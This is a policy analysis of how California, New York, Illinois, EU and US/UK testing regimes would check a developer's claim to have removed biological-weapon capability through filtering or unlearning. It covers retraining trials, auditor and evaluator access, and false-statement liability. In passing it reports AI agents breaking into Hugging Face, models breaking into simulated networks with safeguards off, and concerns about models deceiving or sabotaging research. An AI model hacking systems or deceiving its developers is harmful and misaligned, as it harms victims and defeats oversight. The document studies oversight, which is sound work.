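A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. One such risk is that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon and so contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in a single incident. The virology developer would have to describe how it decides that a model's biological abilities are dangerous, what it does about them and how it uses outside assessors. It could choose its own tests and thresholds. It would have to mention data filtering only if it relied on filtering to reduce the risk.

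New York requires the framework to describe these matters "in detail", a phrase missing from California's law. In both states, the developer can change its framework at any time if it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. If the virology developer dropped a promise to run retraining trials, readers might not find out for a month.

The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it launches the model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took under its framework. It can include all of this in a system card.

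The virology developer could probably comply in a few sentences by reporting that it had filtered the training data, that the model had scored near chance on a hazardous-biology test, and that no outside evaluator had been involved. Developers must disclose the extent of outside involvement, but they don't have to involve anyone. Neither law expressly requires a developer to explain how it counted refusals or whether it tried retraining the model.

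A reader would therefore learn something about whether the ability was absent, but perhaps nothing about whether the removal would last. The report would also be of limited use for checking the identity claim. A developer must publish a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but it describes in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial. If the virology developer treated fine-tuning on a biotechnology client's papers as a minor update, it might not publish a new report.

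If the developer redacts trade secrets or other sensitive passages, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. The developer could easily justify redacting the filter's word list but would have difficulty justifying the redaction of its error rate. Neither law requires an official to approve redactions or expressly entitles an agency to see the redacted text.

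Officials receive some information that the public does not. Large developers must send them summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. If the virology developer kept an unfiltered model for research, a summary might reveal its existence. An official could then ask how it compared with the filtered model, but neither law expressly requires the developer to answer.

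The developer would not normally have to report that the capability removal had failed. The laws define a "critical safety incident" mainly as an event that causes serious harm, though the term also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer. A retraining trial that restored the virology ability would not meet that definition.

The laws make voluntary testing slightly easier. Giving someone a model mainly so they can evaluate it does not count as deploying it, so a developer can let outsiders test a model before publishing a transparency report.

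### What New York's regulator could add

The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the RAISE Act. It "may consider" further reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The law firm Morrison Foerster reads this as allowing the office to impose such requirements. A developer might argue that the office can only consider them, but that reading would make the provision almost pointless.

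Therefore, the office could probably require large developers to report how they counted refusals, what share of the training data a filter removed, and the results of any retraining trials. If a developer left out something a valid rule required, the attorney general could argue that the developer had failed to transmit a "compliant document" and seek the ordinary penalty.

An order to conduct a new retraining trial would be harder to defend, because it would require the developer to run an experiment, not just report what it knew. The office could argue that a developer cannot report on durability without testing it. An order to hand over the weights, or to let officials query the model without its safeguards, would have little basis in a power over reporting and publication.

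Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office every two years. It must contain "all the information required by the office", but the items listed in the law are names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a court would probably not let the office use the statement to obtain a filter's code. The developer must name people responsible for receiving official inquiries, but the law does not expressly require them to answer.

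State senator Andrew Gounardes, who introduced the amendment, has since proposed giving the office a larger role. Another New York State Senate bill from May 2026, also titled *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would require the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. Those standards might include a retraining trial for any developer that relied on a removal claim.

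### When a removal claim becomes a false statement

Under both laws, a frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. These rules cover statements generally, including blog posts and interviews as well as the documents that developers must publish.

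Only the state attorney general can seek penalties for a breach. This would be a civil case, so the attorney general would normally have to prove that the following points were more likely true than not:

1. The company is a large frontier developer, and the statement concerns one of its frontier models or its framework.
2. The statement is about catastrophic risk, the management of that risk, or compliance with the framework.
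3. The statement is false or misleading.
4. The error is material.

The virology developer would probably contest the second point. Both laws exclude risks from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. The developer could argue that its filter removed published papers, so its announcement did not concern catastrophic risk. The attorney general could reply that the danger is a model that helps a user combine those papers and correct laboratory mistakes, which no single paper does. The developer's position would be especially weak if its own framework listed the filter as a protection against biological weapons.

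Neither law defines "material". In other areas of law, a false statement is usually material if it would matter to a reasonable person's decision. A small error in the number of filtered documents would probably not be material, but a false claim that the model lacked virology knowledge probably would be if customers or officials had accepted weaker safeguards because of it.

The attorney general would not have to prove that the developer intended to deceive anyone or that the statement caused harm. But the rule does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Defendants usually have to prove any exception they rely on, although neither law specifies who must prove this one.

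The table shows how the rule might apply to the virology developer, assuming that the error was material.

| What the developer did | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Announced a filter that its managers knew had never run | A violation |
| Ran the filter and checked a sample carefully, but missed protocols in other languages | Probably no violation |
| Suppressed the knowledge by unlearning, announced that it was gone, and never tried retraining | Probably a violation if the ability returns quickly |
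| Restored the ability in its own retraining trial and did not mention it | Probably a violation |
| Published a low score without disclosing that the model had refused most questions | Probably a violation if the refusals explain the score |

In the unlearning case, the developer might sincerely believe its claim. But Deeb and Roger showed in 2024 that retraining could recover most of the knowledge that unlearning appeared to have removed. A large company that employs specialists would struggle to explain why not checking was reasonable. This is the clearest way an unfounded removal claim could violate the law without anyone lying.

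A claim can also become unreasonable later. If a developer makes an honest announcement in January and its own retraining trial contradicts that announcement in March, repeating the claim in April would probably break the rule. The laws do not clearly require the developer to correct the original announcement.

The attorney general would still need evidence of what happened inside the company, which might come from a subpoena or an employee. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a suspected violation to the attorney general. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer who only maintained the data pipeline might not have that responsibility, but could still use California's general whistleblower law.

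The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could face an EU fine of up to $300 million for a misleading answer, but no more than $1 million for a single violation in California. The earlier version of the RAISE Act allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster. Neither state law specifies whether a developer that repeats a false claim in three documents has committed one violation or three.

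### Complaints and lawsuits so far

The first public allegation under SB 53 concerned an ability that OpenAI said its model did not have. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February and rated its cybersecurity risk "high". The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, argued that OpenAI's safety framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed the model could not do.

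OpenAI based that belief on indirect tests and the judgment of its own staff, and acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the ability was absent, because an earlier, less advanced model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also described its framework's wording as ambiguous. The virology developer could defend an untested removal claim in much the same way. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

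In September, the Midas Project alleged at least three more violations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, includes risk tiers for cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had promised to assign each new model a tier in every category but gave none for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied and pointed to evaluations under its separate Preparedness Framework.

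That complaint has a firmer basis than the one in February because anyone can compare the promise with the published reports. If OpenAI had instead promised to filter its training data and failed to, the Midas Project would have had nothing public to compare with the promise.

California's largest case so far relies mainly on older laws. In November, the state sued OpenAI over the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. The cover page cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance provision, not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers misleading business statements generally, so the state does not have to link the statements to a risk of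 mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The attack also exposed a gap in SB 53's reporting rules. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded the attack did not meet the threshold for a reportable incident. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

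California may also need its unfair competition law to enforce training-data disclosures. The legal research group LawAI notes that AB 2013 has no enforcement provision and does not define how detailed a developer's summary must be. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes one brief statement that Google posted to cover all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube.

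As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have won a penalty under SB 53, and no court appears to have ruled on a capability-removal claim under the law.

### The case for "trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November 2026, defends California's approach. It argues that lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early and may leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own safety practices, but requires them to disclose evidence that governments can use to check their claims and write better laws.

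The history of removal claims supports part of this argument. If California had written a test into law in 2024, it might have required a low score on WMDP, which a developer could have achieved with unlearning that a little retraining would reverse. A framework can change as researchers find better tests, and it also turns a voluntary promise into one the state can enforce.

The "verify" part is much weaker. California can read summaries, hear from whistleblowers and take a company to court, but SB 53 does not provide for anyone to repeat the company's tests. Ziosi and colleagues accept that the state needs to improve its ability to evaluate and that more should follow SB 53. Several people involved in the report have since moved to organizations with a stake in the law. One of the report's writers now works at Anthropic, another works at the California office that receives developers' reports,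 and a member of the report's advisory group works at OpenAI.

The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler's objection that companies should not evaluate themselves, and adds that they also write the standards for the evaluation. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low minimum standard, since a company essentially only has to choose a safety plan, follow it and be honest about it.

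This criticism is persuasive for removal claims. A developer that promises a retraining trial can break the law by skipping it, while one that promises only "appropriate testing" faces much less legal risk. Cautious lawyers therefore have a reason to keep the framework vague. New York could reduce that incentive by requiring every large developer to report the same details. Illinois has chosen to require an annual outside audit instead.

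### Federal attempts to override state laws

In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against what it called "the most onerous and excessive" state AI laws. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the order's directives included possible lawsuits against states. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

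An executive order cannot repeal a state law. To displace SB 53 or the RAISE Act, the federal government would need an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. The Trump administration continued to seek a single national law, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* noted in April 2026 that New York's separate standard was in tension with that effort.

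Neither law appears to have been displaced as of early December 2026. SB 53 remains in force, and New York's law is due to take effect in January. But SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If the virology developer sold its model to a federal agency under a contract that prohibited publishing the biology results, the developer could argue that California cannot require it to publish them.

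## Outside auditors and evaluators that developers must admit

Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. In the EU, most leading developers have promised to let independent evaluators test their most capable models before launch. The developer chooses the auditor or evaluator in both places. An Illinois auditor might see the virology developer's filter logs but would probably not retrain the model, while an EU evaluator has a stronger case for being allowed to retrain it but may never see the logs.

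### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, and notes that Illinois enacted it despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

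The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large frontier developers do not need a published safety framework or an auditor until January 1, 2028. A company that first qualifies as a large developer after that date has 90 days before the audit duty begins. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Under the Illinois Act, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the results. The Act does not define "financial interest." Owning shares would clearly count, but an auditor could argue that a separate consulting contract with the developer does not. No state agency approves auditors, and a developer can keep the same one indefinitely.

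The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that had hired a few AI researchers could probably qualify. It would not need a biologist, so the virology developer's auditor might be able to confirm that the filter ran but not to judge whether its word list was any good.

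The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the Act. It may make the auditor read them on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and require confidentiality, but only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. These restrictions make sense for a sample of removed virology papers, but would be harder to justify for a cryptographic fingerprint of the filter logs, which next year's auditor could use to check whether the logs had changed.

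In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor must also disclose conflicts of interest, the audit's methods and the nature of the information reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

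Illinois officials may never see the full audit report. They can ask the developer for access, but the Act allows the developer to redact that copy too. Another provision exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public-records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through an investigation. A developer may not redact a finding merely because it is embarrassing, but the Act does not require anyone outside the company to check the redactions.

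A large developer that fails to have an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. An unfavorable report carries no penalty in itself. But the developer can face the same penalties for breaking its own framework, and the attorney general could use the report to find such violations.

### How far an auditor could go in the virology case

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, and that section mostly requires the developer to publish certain documents and follow its own framework. The auditor does not have to determine whether the model can help make a biological weapon. If the virology developer commits only to "appropriate mitigations" in its framework, the auditor could read a memo about the filter and report that the developer had complied. The auditor would need the processing logs if the developer had instead committed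 to running a particular filter on all training data, to check that it did so.

Like the California and New York laws, the same section prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor must therefore consider the developer's public claims as well as its framework, and could reasonably ask for the evidence behind the launch announcement. The developer might reply that the announcement was reasonable and made in good faith, and offer only the internal test results it relied on, which would still give the auditor more than the public has.

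A new retraining trial is much harder to fit into the Act, because "materials" most naturally means existing documents, data and code, not an experiment the auditor wants to run. But the auditor can still report that nobody has run a trial. For a claim based on unlearning, the lack of one would suggest that the announcement was not reasonable.

| What the developer has written | Would the auditor need filter logs? | Would the auditor need a retraining trial? |
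|---|---|---|
| The framework promises "appropriate mitigations" | Probably not | No |
| The framework promises to filter virology from all training data | Yes | No |
| The framework promises a retraining trial before each launch | Only if it also promises filtering | The developer's records of the trial, but probably not a new one |
| The framework sets a score the model must stay below after retraining | Only if it also promises filtering | The developer's records, and arguably a repeat |
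| The framework omits filtering, but the launch announcement claims removal | Arguably, to check for a false statement | Records of any trial the developer ran |

The Act does not specify who decides what is "reasonably necessary" if the developer and the auditor disagree. An auditor who did not get the logs could refuse to sign the report, or could disclose the gap when describing the information reviewed. An auditor who wants to be rehired next year may prefer to accept the memo. Auditors can recommend improvements only to how the developer ensures compliance, so advice to adopt a tougher biology test might fall outside the report's scope.

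### What EU evaluators should receive

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice bases external testing on a model's risks rather than on the developer's promises. In the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test each model with systemic risk, normally before launch. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks always count as systemic risks. A signatory would therefore need an external evaluator with expertise in these risks to test the virology model, even if its own framework barely mentioned biology.

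The chapter suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators should also get enough computing power to repeat their tests, and engineering help to find refusals that lower a model's score. The developer must not store or analyze the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without permission.

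Under the chapter, evaluators should have, "as appropriate", the version of the model with the fewest safety measures, along with its activations, output probabilities and gradients. That wording leaves room for dispute. A developer could decide that an evaluator who only wants to ask biology questions does not need gradients, and the evaluator would then have to explain why asking questions is not enough.

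The chapter comes close to requiring a retraining trial. When testing a model, signatories must match the skills of the people likely to misuse it, and the chapter gives fine-tuning as one way to bring out a model's abilities. The more they rely on their safety measures, the more thoroughly they must also test those measures under attack, including by fine-tuning. If the virology developer launched without a filter on dangerous questions because it trusted the removal, it would struggle to justify skipping the retraining trial. The chapter lets developers take their release strategy into account, so the developer could point out that its weights are private, but private weights can still be stolen.

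Evaluators may also receive "relevant training data" as part of the information they need. This is a clearer basis for examining what the filter missed than anything in Article 92, which governs experts the Commission appoints. But the developer could offer a sample or a description of the data, and the chapter does not mention filter logs. An evaluator tasked with measuring biological ability may also struggle to show that the logs are necessary.

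The chapter also requires signatories, after launch, to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safety measures. API access can be enough, so these evaluators may be unable to retrain the model. They could still repeat the pre-launch biology test on the virology product. A much higher score would suggest that the developer had changed the model, although a different search tool or prompt might also explain it.

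Developers may not retaliate against these evaluators for their tests or findings, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. The protection has several conditions, including that evaluators not use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety. An evaluator who wants to restore the virology ability would be wise to agree in advance on where to keep the retrained copy and when to delete it.

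### When a signatory can skip outside testing

A signatory does not need external evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have gone through a full risk assessment. The new model must not create materially different risk scenarios or score more than negligibly higher on quick benchmarks. It must also have no known changes that would foreseeably make it materially riskier.

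This exception could apply to the models whose removal claims most need testing. Suppose the virology developer releases a small, cheap model that scores below last year's flagship on both general ability and biology. The low biology score helps the model qualify, but if that score comes from unlearning, the exception removes the outside test most likely to expose a false removal claim. The developer would have to consider whether it had dropped any of the flagship's safeguards. If it had dropped them because it believed its own removal claim, it might wrongly conclude that the risk had not increased.

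The other exception applies if the signatory cannot find a qualified evaluator. The signatory must have started looking early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. The chapter does not address qualified evaluators who apply but then turn the work down because the developer offers too little time or access. A developer could try to avoid an evaluation by offering unattractive terms.

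### Who has signed and what signing means

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not on the list. Many signatories do not make models advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply, and its drafters assumed that it would cover only about 5 to 15 developers.

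The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) notes that companies that decline to sign do not get that certainty. The Code has no fines of its own, so if the virology developer signed and then refused to admit an evaluator, the Commission would have to show that the developer had breached the Act. The broken promise would, however, make the developer's other evidence of compliance less convincing.

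Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports that Meta refused to sign the Code because it believed the Code restricted innovation. Article 55 of the Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk but does not expressly require outside evaluators. The European Commission nevertheless calls external evaluators a "key element" of assessing and reducing systemic risks under that article. A developer that has not signed the Code could therefore expect questions if it tested a removal claim only with its own staff, but it could reasonably argue that it had broken no rule.

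### Who chooses, pays and sets the questions

| | Illinois audit | EU Code, before launch | EU Code, after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the outsider | The developer | The developer | The developer, using criteria it publishes |
| Who pays | The developer | Not specified, but the developer must ensure adequate resources | Access is free, but the Code does not fund the work |
| Who sets the questions | The Act and the developer's framework | The Code's testing standards and the developer's risk scenarios | Largely the evaluator |
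| Who sees the results | The public and state officials, with redactions | The developer, and the AI Office through the developer's reporting | The evaluator can publish |
| What happens if the developer admits nobody | A penalty of up to $1 million, then $3 million | No separate penalty under the Code | No separate penalty under the Code |

The developer's control over hiring could influence an outsider even if nobody interferes with the work. Suppose a small evaluation company earns €1.5 million of its €2 million annual revenue from the virology developer. It owns no shares in the developer and receives the same fee whatever it finds, so it would meet the explicit payment rule in Illinois. But an unfavorable finding could cost it three-quarters of its revenue. The Code's definition of independence is stricter because it excludes financial dependence, but it sets no limit on how much revenue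 can come from one client.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organizations proposed further protections in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published in September. They want evaluators to have no other significant business with the developer, control over what they write, and funding that continues even if their findings are unflattering. They also want evaluators to have the same access as senior employees doing similar risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. The funding proposal addresses a gap in the Illinois and EU schemes, under which a developer can hire a different evaluator next time.

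Several signatories, including Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, run organizations that developers might hire, so they have an interest in making such work more common. But some of them would also lose business under the conditions, because an evaluator could no longer sell the same developer other significant services. The letter cites the AEF-1 standard as an example of suitable terms and links to early uses by the evaluators SecureBio, METR and Transluce.

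### Whether there are enough qualified evaluators

Under the Code, evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models, and adequate information security. If they need confidential information, they must agree to protect it. The chapter's examples of suitable individual qualifications are a relevant PhD, having helped design a widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. A virologist with a doctorate could meet one of these without ever having fine-tuned a model, so checking a removal claim requires a team with both subject expertise and fine-tuning experience.

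The AI Office wants to make such judgments more consistent by scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organizations at an online workshop on July 15, 2026. According to the European Commission, participants were generally positive but asked for clarifications and suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The AI Office may publish only parts of the system, and its views could still change. The Commission said in its invitation that the workshop concerned evaluators hired by developers, not the experts the Commission appoints.

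For the January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, the European Commission has asked whether evaluators should have public grades, who should award them, and whether individuals should rotate or wait before moving between jobs. It also asked how to credit work that evaluators cannot discuss because of confidentiality agreements. The last question matters for removal claims because a specialist's most relevant experience may be a private test of another developer's unlearning.

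Estimates of the supply of evaluators vary. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for developers, reported that few outside organizations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that a lack of technical standards made their methods inconsistent. Its members stand to gain from a shortage, which makes it easier for them to use the Code's exception. The European Commission counted more than 70 organizations at a workshop on model evaluation in December 2024, but attendance does not show that an organization can test a model for hazardous biology or keep the model's weights secure.

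A rough calculation suggests that the total amount of work is manageable. Suppose ten developers each launch three models a year that need outside testing, and one team takes 20 business days to test one model for one risk. The chapter always covers four risks: weapons such as biological ones, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Testing for all four would take

10 × 3 × 4 × 20 = 2,400 team-days a year,

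or the full-time work of between ten and eleven teams, if each works 230 days. The weapons tests alone would need fewer than three teams. In practice, developers often launch models within weeks of each other, and a team that has advised one of them may not be independent enough to test its model. A careful retraining trial could also take longer than 20 days.

A public list of qualified evaluators would make it harder for a developer to claim that it couldn't find one. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers see EU Commission build ‘network of evaluators’* that the Commission's network might be used to produce a shortlist for both companies and the Commission. If the AI Office published its scores, the virology developer would have to explain why it had passed over every listed team with experience in both biology and retraining.

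## Voluntary testing agreements in the United States and United Kingdom

Government specialists in the US and the UK test leading AI models before launch, but only if the developer agrees. Neither country's testing institute can order a developer to hand over a model, and no law penalizes a developer for refusing. Even so, the institutes have received some of the deepest access that outsiders are publicly known to have had, including versions of commercial models without safeguards. No public record shows that they have used this access to check whether filtering or unlearning removed a capability.

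### The American agreements since 2024

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards and does not regulate AI companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), NIST was to receive each company's major new models before and after public release. The agreements did not provide for the public to see how the testing went, and they did not cover other leading developers.

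A memorandum of understanding normally records what two parties intend to do, without creating duties a court would enforce. If the virology developer signed one and then withheld its model, NIST could complain but probably could not get a court order for access. Any confidentiality terms would be more likely to bind, but they would mainly restrict the testers.

The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

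More companies joined in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. These agreements are separate from the contracts that let the Pentagon use companies' models in its own work. Meta still had not joined in June, when the White House publicly urged it to submit its models (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). A public appeal was the government's main option because it had no penalty to threaten.

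### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that gave the security agencies a larger part in testing. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a process with four steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests that measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model scores high enough to be a "covered frontier model".
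3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

All of this is voluntary for the developer. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize requiring a license or approval to release a model.

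The process would be of little use in the virology case. It would not cover a model with modest hacking skills, regardless of the model's biology capabilities. If a model's hacking skills did bring it before government testers, the order does not instruct them to ask about viruses. The order also does not specify the form of access, so a developer could take part by offering an ordinary API account. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face "more probing questions about model architecture, training data, and red-teaming results". Testers would come closest to examining the process claim by asking about training data, but the developer would be free not to answer.

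The 30-day limit was a compromise. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Thirty days include about 21 working days, just over the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice suggests for most evaluations, while 14 days would have included only 10. But 30 days is the maximum under the order, so a developer could offer three days without breaking any rule.

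### The framework nobody outside can read

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying they finished on time. On August 4, officials reviewed the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) describes this version as the current draft, so some terms may still have been open. The White House planned to show the details only to companies that might take part.

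Smaller developers disliked the secrecy, as the title of Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, suggests. A group of advocacy organizations disliked it too, and their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework. The next day, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

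There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, because publishing them could help someone cheat, but a list of the types of access testers had could be published without that risk. A customer who heard that the virology model had "completed federal testing" would need to know whether the testers could retrain it or had only sent it questions.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes. Liu proposes adding federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and, unlike the auditors that developers hire in Illinois, do not depend on developers for money. However, the four centers Liu names were chosen for their work on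 AI and cybersecurity, so a biology test would need other specialists.

### The September accord and the December deadlines

On September 29, 2026, after a summer of incidents with AI agents, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies announced voluntary safety standards. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) gives their formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes them as a path toward self-regulation. Their main parts are internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

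The accord had no timetable until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reproduces the timetable that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
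| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board for a compliance review |

The commitments remain voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, which broke the news, as calling the accord "nonbinding". Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

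Companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards those auditors would check are due. The companies will also write those standards themselves, so an auditor would examine the virology filter only if the developer had made filtering one of its controls. Still, under the accord, six large companies would have auditors a year before Illinois requires any company to have one. A company that gives its auditor access to filter logs in 2027 would find it harder to argue in 2028 that an Illinois auditor does not need them.

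If the virology developer copied its promise of an external audit from the accord into the safety framework it publishes under California law, the state attorney general could enforce that promise, although the White House could not.

### The UK institute

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up after the first international AI safety summit, in 2023, where leading developers agreed to let governments test their models. In 2025 the government also signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which is legally binding. No statute gives UK AISI the power to demand a model, enter a company's premises or fine a developer.

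In July 2024, the newly elected Labour government said it would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models. No such law appears to be in force as of early December 2026. If the virology developer refused to let UK AISI test its model, the institute could therefore only report the refusal or test the public version as a customer.

The institute's influence comes from its expertise and its budget. The Associated Press reports that CAISSI is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which would put UK AISI's at roughly $80 million. A computing contract like the one O'Brien and colleagues used to train their small models would take nearly 5% of CAISSI's annual budget but about 0.6% of UK AISI's.

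### What testers have received

The American and British institutes published their first results in late 2024, in joint reports on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. They had tested both models before release, on biology among other subjects, but published the reports after the models had launched. The US institute also tried publicly known jailbreaks on the Anthropic model and found that most of them got past the built-in safeguards.

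The institutes had gained deeper access by September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with them. OpenAI described giving UK AISI "helpful-only" models, which do not refuse requests, along with prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse and the written reasoning of its safety monitor. It also switched off individual protections so UK AISI could test the rest. Anthropic described providing configurations ranging from fully protected to unprotected, along with the scores its filters assigned to each conversation.

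The most recent example is UK AISI's December 1, 2026, report on GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. With OpenAI's safeguards off, both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. However, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

| Access | Publicly known example | What it would add in the virology case |
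|---|---|---|
| Model before release | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, 2024 | An early check on absence, if customers later get the same weights |
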